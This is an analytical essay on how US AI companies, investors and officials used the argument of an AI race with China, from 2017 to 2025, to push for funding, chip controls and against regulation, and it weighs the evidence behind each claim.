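# The appeal to beating China in United States AI policy and industry lobbying, 2023 to 2025

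## The argument, its parts, and where it came from before 2023

Between 2023 and 2025, American AI companies, their investors, a congressional commission and the White House all argued that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to win it. They used this claim to support different policies: more federal money, fewer state laws, looser copyright rules, and both tighter and looser limits on chip sales to China. They all relied on the beat-China argument, that the United States should adopt some policy because it would otherwise lose an AI race to China.

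Scale AI gave a plain example of the appeal in January 2025. On the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, it bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell him that "America must win the AI war". The company, then worth $14 billion, hires hundreds of thousands of contractors to label and generate the data on which other firms train their models (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). The advertisement pointed readers to a letter from Alexandr Wang, its founder and chief executive, with five requests. Wang asked the government to move its AI spending towards data and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) and to outspend China on putting AI to use. He also asked it to set up a task force to review workforce rules, make federal data ready for AI by 2027, and produce an energy plan within 100 days. Finally, he asked for regulation sector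 by sector, with federal standards for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the letter from Scale AI comes to roughly this:

1. Chinese AI models were more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer are, and China's government spends about ten times what the US government does on putting AI to use.
2. China is a party to a technological arms race, and measures its own government spending against America's.
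3. If the United States stays on its current course, it may fall behind and stay there.
4. The five steps would put the United States on the way to victory.

Conclusion: the new administration should take the five steps.

Each premise represents a recurring type of claim. A capability claim is about how close Chinese AI, chips or compute are to those of the United States. An intent claim is about what the Chinese government or Chinese companies are trying to achieve. A stakes claim is about what happens if China wins. Wang's letter includes little about the stakes, but Albergotti reports that Wang has long warned of a Chinese military advantage and a higher risk of war. A policy claim is that the proposed measure would change who wins.

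The conclusion needs all four claims. Suppose Wang is right about capability, and a fair test shows the best Chinese model level with the best American one. The requested increase in federal spending on data still does not follow if Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals and has no finish line in mind. Nor does it follow if the runner-up can buy or copy the technology a year later at little cost, or if federal money is too small beside private investment to change the result. To use invented numbers, if the capability claim is 60% likely, and the intent, stakes and policy claims are each 70% likely given that the claims before them hold, the chance that all four hold is about 21%. A benchmark result that raised the capability claim to 95% would raise the total only to about 33%.

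The beat-China argument relies on a claim about China's intent. Even if a country can win a race without trying, the argument still has to include some account of what Beijing would do with its lead, which is also a claim about intent. The policy may still be good for other reasons. Putting federal data in order might be worth doing even if China had no AI industry, but the beat-China argument would then not be a reason to do it.

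The capability claim also supports the argument only if it puts China fairly close to the United States, because there is no hurry if China is far behind and five steps will not help much if it is far ahead. Wang called American commercial systems the best in the world, warned of falling behind, and closed by offering to help "maintain our lead". These statements are consistent only if the American lead is small and shrinking.

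### What counts as support

People who make such claims either back them with a measurement (a test result or statistic), a document (an official text or statement), or an inference from other facts, or assert them without support.

Most of Wang's letter is assertion. He gave no source for the ten-to-one spending gap or for the claim that Chinese models had caught up. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from an AI policy news site, he had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The two figures may describe different things, since the one in the letter covers only government spending on implementation and adoption, but without sources it is hard to tell. His warning about staying behind is at least an inference from the present trajectory.

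Claims made without support can still be true. Wang offered no support for his claim about Chinese models, but it looked much stronger within days. The day before the advertisement, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took R1 as a sign that the race was "very competitive".

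Wang also had a commercial interest in what he proposed. He said that 90% of federal AI spending went to algorithms and 10% to compute and data together, and he proposed 60% for compute, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms. On those figures, the share for data, Scale AI's business, would at least triple. He also told Albergotti that safety was not the top goal and that "leadership is the number one goal". Albergotti thought it a huge mistake to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype, and he is right that a seller can be correct about the product. Still, Wang's interest is a good reason to ask where the ten-to-one figure came from.

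### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

American worry about an AI race dates from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for Chinese AI to match advanced levels worldwide by 2020, for some of its technologies to lead by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also set 2030 targets of more than 1 trillion renminbi for the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion for related industries.

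Both sides of the later dispute can find support in the plan. It sought a "first-mover advantage", called AI a new focus of international competition, and included national defence among the technology's uses. It also conceded that China lagged developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Many of its goals concerned diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, in intelligent manufacturing, medical care and services for an ageing population. The plan is solid support for the claim that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI, but it is disputed whether it shows a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks.

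In the plan, the State Council argued that developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security and were trying to seize the initiative, so China had to seize it as well. The beat-China argument applies the same reasoning to China.

That same summer, Sam Altman of OpenAI was making a much stronger claim in private, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 profile in *The New Yorker*, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Altman told US intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was already under way in China, and said OpenAI could keep up only with billions in federal funding. When they pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he promised an official evidence but never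 provided it. American intelligence officials investigated and found no sign of such a project, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. An official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Altman's reply, which thezvi also quotes, is that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. This is not a denial. But Farrow and Marantz were reporting on meetings almost nine years in the past, and a failed search for a secret programme does not prove that there was none. Thezvi thinks the claim was false at the time, however Altman worded it. The published account more safely supports the narrower conclusion that he asked for billions on the basis of an assertion.

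Farrow and Marantz also reported on a fundraising idea inside OpenAI called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, recalled that the goal was to create a prisoner's dilemma among nations, in which each government would feel it had to pay because the others might. He said that not funding OpenAI would become "kind of dangerous". OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman says he was not serious about the plan, and the company abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. If the reporting is right, people at OpenAI understood early that fear of a rival state could raise money, whatever the rival was doing.

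Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made an early public argument against regulation that appealed to competition with China. He appeared before the Senate on 10 April 2018, after the political research firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. According to the US Congress record, Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg favoured simpler explanations of what companies do with data, and complete control for users over what they share. He also asked for room to innovate, saying that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms had to be able to work on them "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

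Later in the hearing, Zuckerberg called Chinese internet companies a "strategic and competitive threat", according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) describes an Associated Press photograph of his notes. They included an answer in case a senator asked about splitting up the company, which said that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". He had thus prepared the same argument against a break-up that he used against consent rules, though the two measures are quite different.

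Zuckerberg gave the senators no evidence on face recognition, but Quartz reported that China had three billion-dollar companies devoted to it, while the United States had no equivalent. Quartz attributed this largely to the backing of the Chinese government, which openly used the technology for public surveillance. If that is right, American consent rules had little to do with the gap, and lighter rules would not have closed it. The evidence strongly supports the claim that China was ahead, but it does not support the claim Zuckerberg needed, that consent rules would hold American companies back.

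The stakes he described were commercial. Over the next few years, the defence industry and the Pentagon extended the argument to military AI. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military on AI. Scale AI and the data-analysis company Palantir pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget on the same grounds. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022.

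The argument took official form in March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress set up this temporary commission through a 2018 defense bill. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). The commission was separate from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on China each year.

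Schmidt and Work made all four claims in the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They described China as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, nearly a paraphrase of the 2030 goal. They feared that AI tools would be weapons of first resort in future wars, and that China's use of AI for surveillance and repression would spread abroad. They wanted $40 billion for federal AI research (which they called a modest down payment), perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip-making, and hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years.

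The claim about intent has the clearest support. Elsewhere in the report, in a line quoted by HSToday, the commissioners wrote that China "is determined to surpass us in AI leadership", and the Chinese government gave fair grounds for that inference when it published a date for leading the world. The capability claim is harder to judge because "peer in many areas" is so vague that hardly any test could refute it. The State Council had listed algorithms and high-end chips among China's weaknesses four years earlier, but much can change in that time.

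Parts of the case did not depend on a race. Schmidt and Work named the shortage of skilled people as the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. They also warned that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Losing that supply would hurt the United States regardless of how good Chinese models were. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* argued that the report was warmly received in government because it bolstered what senior policymakers in both parties already believed.

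The commissioners also recommended tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and other countries. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on sales of both to China. Transformer, citing *WIRED*'s reporting, traces the key work to a handful of people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that shares a funder with Transformer. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission.

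Altman, Zuckerberg and the Pentagon's suppliers had all used China to argue for speeding America up, through money or freedom from rules. The chip controls were meant to slow China down. The case for them depends on a different claim, that Chinese developers cannot keep up without the best chips and cannot get or make enough of them some other way. American companies later fought over the controls, with chip sellers and AI developers invoking the same race for opposite ends. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls, and according to Transformer, key members of the administration then grew increasingly concerned about AGI.

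## 2023 and 2024: China as the answer to a pause, to licensing and to California's safety bill

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American politicians began to discuss binding rules for AI. People who thought those rules went too far brought up China almost immediately.

### The pause letter and the licensing debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The signatories also complained of a race, but they meant one between laboratories, which they called "out-of-control"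 in a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post.

Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, told the *Australian Financial Review* on 6 April that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". His other remarks, reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023), were close to the signatories' views. He thought people might be understating the dangers, said that large models behaved in ways nobody understood, and feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released products without knowing what they were doing. He wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails because few people in government understood the technology. China was therefore his main reason for rejecting the pause, but he offered no evidence about it.

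Schmidt's claim is nearly certain if it means only that the gap would narrow while American laboratories stopped for six months and Chinese ones carried on. To show that the pause would change who wins, he needed China to be about six months behind, or the pause to last much longer. The signs in April 2023 pointed to a wider gap. Baidu had just launched Ernie Bot, its reply to ChatGPT, and Prakash reports that the launch disappointed investors so badly that the company lost $3 billion in market value. If China was two years behind, a six-month pause would have left it at least eighteen months behind.

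Schmidt could have made a stronger argument from the length of the pause. The signatories had asked for "at least" six months, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and a pause without a fixed end could use up any lead. They had also asked for the pause to include all key actors, which would cover Chinese laboratories, so Schmidt was assuming that those laboratories would refuse or cheat. He may well have been right, but he did not defend that claim about their intent. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, also declined to pause, and Prakash reports only that he preferred regulation.

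In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should require developers to get a license to build or release the most capable models. At the same hearing, he warned of the danger of slowing American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". He still wanted rules, but he saw competition with China as a reason to write them carefully. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley similarly proposed a framework that combined a licensing body for advanced models with export controls to keep such models away from China. Congress did not enact a licensing scheme.

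### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the most ambitious version of the argument in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the firm's site. He spends most of it on five other fears. He rejects the claims that AI will kill everyone, flood society with harmful speech, destroy jobs or worsen inequality. He accepts the fifth, that bad people will misuse AI, but he thinks existing law and AI-based defences can deal with that. He then calls China winning global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

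Andreessen wrote that China's Communist Party sees AI as a tool of "authoritarian population control, full stop", and intends to spread it through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. He warned that this darker vision could displace the Western way of life. He did not say how close China was to the United States in AI, but he argued that companies of every size should build as fast as they can, that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and that government should help push American AI to dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself".

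He linked to press coverage of Chinese surveillance and a translation of the State Council's 2017 plan to support the claim about intent. These sources support part of what he says, since Chinese authorities do use AI to watch people and the plan lists public security among AI's uses. But the plan also has many civilian goals, which contradict the words "full stop".

Andreessen also argued that nobody can contain AI because it is only "math and code", freely available and soon to be everywhere, like air. If so, it is hard to see how either country could dominate it. And if Chinese dominance is the greatest risk, freely releasing the best American models is an odd remedy, since Chinese developers can download them too. He could answer that restrictions would fail anyway and would only handicap Americans. That position is coherent, but it relies on the technology spreading easily, which would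 make a lead less valuable.

The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that Andreessen questions the motives of AI's critics but never examines his own, even though he gets richer as AI succeeds. This is a fair complaint about Andreessen's candour, but it does not rebut his argument.

Andreessen was open about how well the argument worked. On Joe Rogan's podcast that July, he said he could have two conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). In one, the government hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once he mentioned China, the official wanted those companies to succeed. On the critics' side, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China gets things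 done. Neither measured the effect, but they disagree about most of the rest of the debate, which makes their agreement here more believable.

### Wang and the threefold spending gap

A House Armed Services subcommittee put Andreessen's essay into the record of its hearing of 18 July 2023, along with *The AI War and How to Win It* by Alexandr Wang, who testified at the hearing. According to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Wang said that China was on track that year "to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI". He did not say who in China was doing the spending. Time reported that China was spending three times more than the United States, while Fox News reported that the Chinese government was spending three times as much as the American government. These claims differ, and Wang's sources support neither.

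For the Chinese total, Wang relied on CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a short item from China's state broadcaster. Its $14.75 billion figure is a forecast by the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) of all spending in China's AI industry, by companies as well as the state. Wang had therefore compared spending across China's whole AI market with spending by the American government alone.

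A like-for-like comparison was readily available in IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023), which put the American share of the world total at more than half. That share was at least $77 billion, over five times the Chinese figure. IDC also expected China's market to grow more slowly than the world's, at about 21% a year compared with 27%.

Representative Richard McCormick pointed out that the comparison left out private American investment, which he said was a huge advantage, and asked how the two countries compared once it was included. Wang agreed that the private money was "an incredible sum" but then applied the ratio to military AI, saying "that is where China is investing 3X more". He said the Chinese military spent between 1% and 2% of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon spent between 0.1% and 0.2%.

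Wang had a much better source for military spending in *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy collected 18,354 public equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020, and judged that 343 of them, or 1.9%, involved AI or autonomy. They applied that share to an equipment budget of about $86 billion to get a lower bound of $1.6 billion a year for Chinese military spending on AI. Their upper bound of $2.7 billion came from an earlier estimate of Chinese defence research on AI. They put the Pentagon's AI spending in 2020 at between $800 million and $1.3 billion.

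| Military spending per year | China | United States | China as a multiple of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, on the American count | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| With American unmanned and autonomous systems added | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | 0.3 to 1.1 |

The first row of the table, calculated from Fedasiuk and colleagues' figures, includes a threefold gap near the top of its range. The second row is the fairer comparison, because the American figure in the first row leaves out $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for intelligent or autonomous systems, while 35% of the Chinese contracts they counted were for vehicles of that kind. They concluded that Chinese spending was "likely on par" with American spending. Their institution, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called it "roughly equivalent" in the study's opening summary.

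All of these numbers are rough. Fedasiuk and colleagues calculated a share of contracts by number and applied it to spending. They also warn that the most expensive Chinese projects are probably secret, so China may have been spending far more than they could see. The Next Web's *Why China’s ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) rejects such estimates altogether on the ground that all AI is military AI. On that view, the relevant comparison is the two countries' total AI spending, where the United States was far ahead.

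At the start of the hearing, Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had said that China was spending almost ten times as much as the United States "as a percent of their military budget". Wang's percentages give the same tenfold ratio and may be the source of the ten-to-one figure in his 2025 letter to Trump, though they measure shares of military budgets rather than amounts spent.

Wang told the subcommittee that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and that it led in talent and chips. In May he had described the country as in a "relatively precarious position". His case for urgency rested mainly on the spending ratio, which was the weakest number he gave.

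### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the argument was used against a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a size that few if any released models had reached. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, guard it against theft, and remain able to shut down the copies they controlled. Outside auditors would have checked compliance from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

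Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to write to their representatives. Transformer, which reports the campaign, quotes no evidence for this claim. According to *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024), Casado, a partner at the firm, was among the most forceful of the many venture capitalists who fought the bill.

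Supporters answered that the bill mostly asked the largest developers to do what they had already promised. Several had publicly committed to safety testing in 2023 and 2024, so the extra cost should have been small compared with the $100 million cost of training a model. The bill also covered any company that offered such a model in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so a developer would not have avoided the rules by moving its headquarters. Some supporters also made a national security case for the bill. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, backed it because it would make developers protect their models from theft by America's adversaries. If a Chinese agency steals a model's trained parameters, it gets most of what the developer paid for, so a security rule could plausibly protect an American lead.

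Opponents had a stronger case on open-weight models. A developer that publishes its model cannot control what others do with it, and might stop publishing if it feared a lawsuit over their misuse. Chinese open-weight models could then become the default around the world. This argument is about which country's models people build on, so it is considerably narrower than the slogan on the website. Wiener partly addressed the concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the risk of a lawsuit remained.

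Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He did not mention China in his veto message, though lobbyists may have pressed the China argument on him in private. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and worried about curtailing innovation. The following year, opponents of state laws used the China argument in Washington to support a federal override.

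### Chinese rules and the policy claim

People who say that American rules hand China the lead are assuming that Chinese developers work under lighter ones. Schmidt claimed in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, disputed both ideas. Toner worked at CSET and sat on the board of OpenAI, whose chief executive had just given the Senate the warning that the article disputed.

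They made two separate arguments. The first was that China trailed in capability by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system from 2021, had impressed the press because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. But its makers had reached that number by combining several models, and more parameters do not by themselves make a model better. Chinese laboratories also depended on reproducing foreign research, so slowing the American industry would probably slow the Chinese one too.

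Their second argument was that Chinese developers already faced much heavier regulation. Rules in force since January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and a draft rule from April would have made them responsible for the truth of both a model's output and its training data. Censorship made this worse, because nobody knew how to keep a language model off forbidden subjects without making it less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models could not even count to ten, since eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Wang had similarly told the House subcommittee that China was likely to "squash" much of the technology because it was impossible to censor, and he counted American free speech as an advantage.

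Within weeks, China finished its own rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. Companies whose public services could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. In early 2024 a national standards committee specified the tests. A developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The developer also needed 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so that a model could not pass by refusing everything.

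The United States had nothing comparable, so on paper Schmidt's claim was backwards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but they did not need its approval to release anything.

The best reply is that the Chinese rules don't slow companies down, because they are largely about political content, and a company can deal with much of that after training, with filters and some extra tuning. The interim measures exempt research and development that does not reach the public. The April draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the interim measures only require them to take effective steps to improve it. Beijing also wants growth, and officials can enforce the rules loosely. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the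 end of August, after the government approved it. Even if the rules caused all of that delay, Baidu's engineers could keep working on the model in the meantime.

This reply is a strong objection to Toner, Xiao and Ding's view that the Chinese rules could prove a serious impediment. DeepSeek built R1 under those rules, and by January 2025 the claim of "years, not months" was hard to defend. But the reply gives little support to the other side. If a Chinese company can pass a government test before release and still catch up, such a test is not enough to make a country lose the race. Defending the policy claim would require showing that an American rule such as SB 1047, which covered training and security and carried the threat of lawsuits, would burden developers far more than the Chinese rules do. The campaigners against the bill asserted this without trying to estimate the difference.

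Toner, Xiao and Ding also had evidence that Chinese developers relied on foreign chips, a constraint that matters more than either country's regulations. Among the Chinese language models they examined, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones. A developer can filter a model's answers in a few months, but it cannot train a large model without chips.

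## 2024: the claim that the first country to reach AGI wins for good

Most people who invoked competition with China in 2023 described an ongoing contest in which China might gain customers, influence or military strength, but the United States could win them back later. In 2024, several widely read essays described something closer to a race to AGI, and the boldest argued that the first country to reach it could stay ahead for good.

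This made the beat-China argument much more powerful, because very high stakes can make up for weak support elsewhere in the argument. A 5% chance of permanent Chinese rule would justify a great deal of spending, even if most of it turned out to be unnecessary, whereas a 5% chance of losing some export markets would justify little. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". But a measure is justified only if it reduces that 5% chance without adding an equally bad risk, such as people losing control of an AI they built in a hurry.

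### How a short lead becomes a permanent one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Companies may build AGI as soon as 2027.
2. AGI can do AI research, so it speeds up its own improvement and leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, about a year later.
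3. Superintelligence also does military research, and packs a century of progress into less than a decade.
4. A country with a lead of a year or more, and perhaps only months, can disarm its rivals, including their nuclear forces.
5. That country can then prevent anyone from catching up.

The date in the first step comes from a critique on the national security site Lawfare, and the one-year interval comes from the *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner made the military argument in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

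The claim depends on what AGI means. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that standard through sales of office software without ever designing a weapon. The second step of the argument requires something more specific, the ability to do AI research with little human help.

Aschenbrenner modeled the third and fourth steps on the Gulf War of 1991. An American-led coalition, which he credited with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. If AI fits a century of technological progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years equals the coalition's 20 to 30. At that tenfold speed, a two-month lead equals less than two years of ordinary progress. A six-month lead would equal 20 years only if progress were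 40 times as fast as usual.

He did think "mere months" could be decisive if AI improved explosively, but for a different reason. In those months, a country might go from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI that could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, before anyone had built many new weapons.

The fifth step depends partly on what the leading government chooses to do with its lead. If China is a year behind and keeps going, it reaches superintelligence a year later. The United States wins for good only if it uses that year to stop China, by force, by sabotage, or by a threat strong enough to make Beijing give up. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to wait until an American victory was certain and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous technology. He also expected tremendous incentives for a first strike before then.

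Aschenbrenner also wanted a long lead because he thought developers might need to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of the process to make sure they could control their systems. They could do that with a lead of two years but not with one of two months. This gives people who worry about AI safety a good reason to care about who is ahead, but only if the leader uses its lead for safety. A government that believes a few months will decide the outcome will be reluctant to pause for six.

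### What the essays offered as evidence about China

Aschenbrenner gave specific reasons to think China could catch up with the United States, though he rated its models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. China could apparently make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, and he estimated that Huawei's were only two to three times worse value for money. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also argued that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained models.

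The figures on chips and power are measurements or estimates based on measurements, though he conceded that it was unclear how many such chips China could make. He also predicted that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened security. This claim is harder for outsiders to check, because thieves and victims both tend to keep quiet. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further and called all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

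If rivals can easily copy the technology, the first country to reach AGI is less likely to keep its lead. Andreessen's essay had the same problem. Aschenbrenner recognized this, which is why he put so much emphasis on securing the laboratories.

Aschenbrenner wrote that he did "genuinely not know" what the Chinese Communist Party wanted. He expected an extraordinary effort "if and when" it woke up to AGI, so the most detailed case for an AGI race assumed that China had not fully joined it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that it still had not. Aschenbrenner cited the mass detention of Uyghurs, the repression in Hong Kong and the threats to Taiwan. These are good reasons to fear what Beijing would do with a decisive advantage, but they do not show that it was seeking one through AGI.

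Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. According to Transformer, the fund is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so it stands to gain if people build what he called for. As with Wang, this is a reason to check his figures rather than reject them, since someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would probably buy the same shares. High returns would not prove him right about the stakes either, because heavy spending on AI can raise those shares even if no country ever gains a decisive advantage.

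Sam Altman offered much less support for the claim in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, *Who will control the future of AI?* He described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian alternative, and wrote that there was "no third option". He cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world". China's aim is well documented, but leading a field is far less than ruling the world. Putin made his remark to students in 2017, and it is evidence about what he believed or wanted them to believe, not about China.

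Altman described a mostly commercial mechanism. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reports that he called infrastructure "destiny" and argued that early broadband had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. OpenAI needs vast amounts of compute, so it would benefit from the construction. An early lead in infrastructure may well be valuable for decades, but a country that falls behind can still build more later.

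Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more careful argument that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He preferred the term "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to run as millions of copies, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. He proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and delay or block its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition.

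Amodei's case for the entente includes no evidence of how good Chinese AI was. He argued that AI would probably help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, and that trade had not made China liberal, though American policymakers had hoped it would. Elsewhere in the essay he weakened the case for a sudden, permanent victory. He expected experiments, hardware and human institutions to slow even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in a note he predicted that AI building better AI would matter less than readers might imagine. If he was right, a coalition a few months ahead might not have time to turn its lead into military superiority. Amodei allowed for this, saying that the advantage might be temporary and that democracies "may be able" to make it durable.

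The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* that if the United States races China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". This objection also applies to Aschenbrenner's argument, because whoever builds a superintelligence first gains a military advantage only if they can control it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both acknowledged the problem of control, but a race makes it harder to solve.

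Eight days after the November presidential election, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, warned an audience in Washington of a looming "compute gap", a phrase that recalls the Cold War "missile gap". According to the transcript, CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), he supported his case with the same two points as Altman, but gave Putin's line as "whoever wins AI wins the world". He said the United States would need almost 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030, and that investors around the world had $175 billion ready for AI infrastructure. He gave no figure for Chinese compute with which to measure the gap.

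Lehane later told the Brunswick Social Value Review (2025) that the American lead was between six months and three years. On Aschenbrenner's account, that range covers both a dangerously close race and a comfortable lead. Lehane's requests in November included faster permits, new transmission lines and government commitments to buy compute, all of which would help OpenAI whatever the size of the lead.

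### What Biden's officials believed

Some of this thinking had already reached the White House. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, organised an exercise on how an AI arms race with China might go. It may have covered the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Three days before leaving office in January 2025, Sullivan warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported the warning, also described private conversations in which Biden's senior officials said, in effect, that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first.

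Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gives a less dramatic account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He helped design the 2022 chip controls and says they made sense without any assumption about AGI, because China could use the chips for nuclear weapons and cryptology. He divides the competition into three contests: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and putting them to use in national security. He thinks the United States could build the best models and still fall behind.

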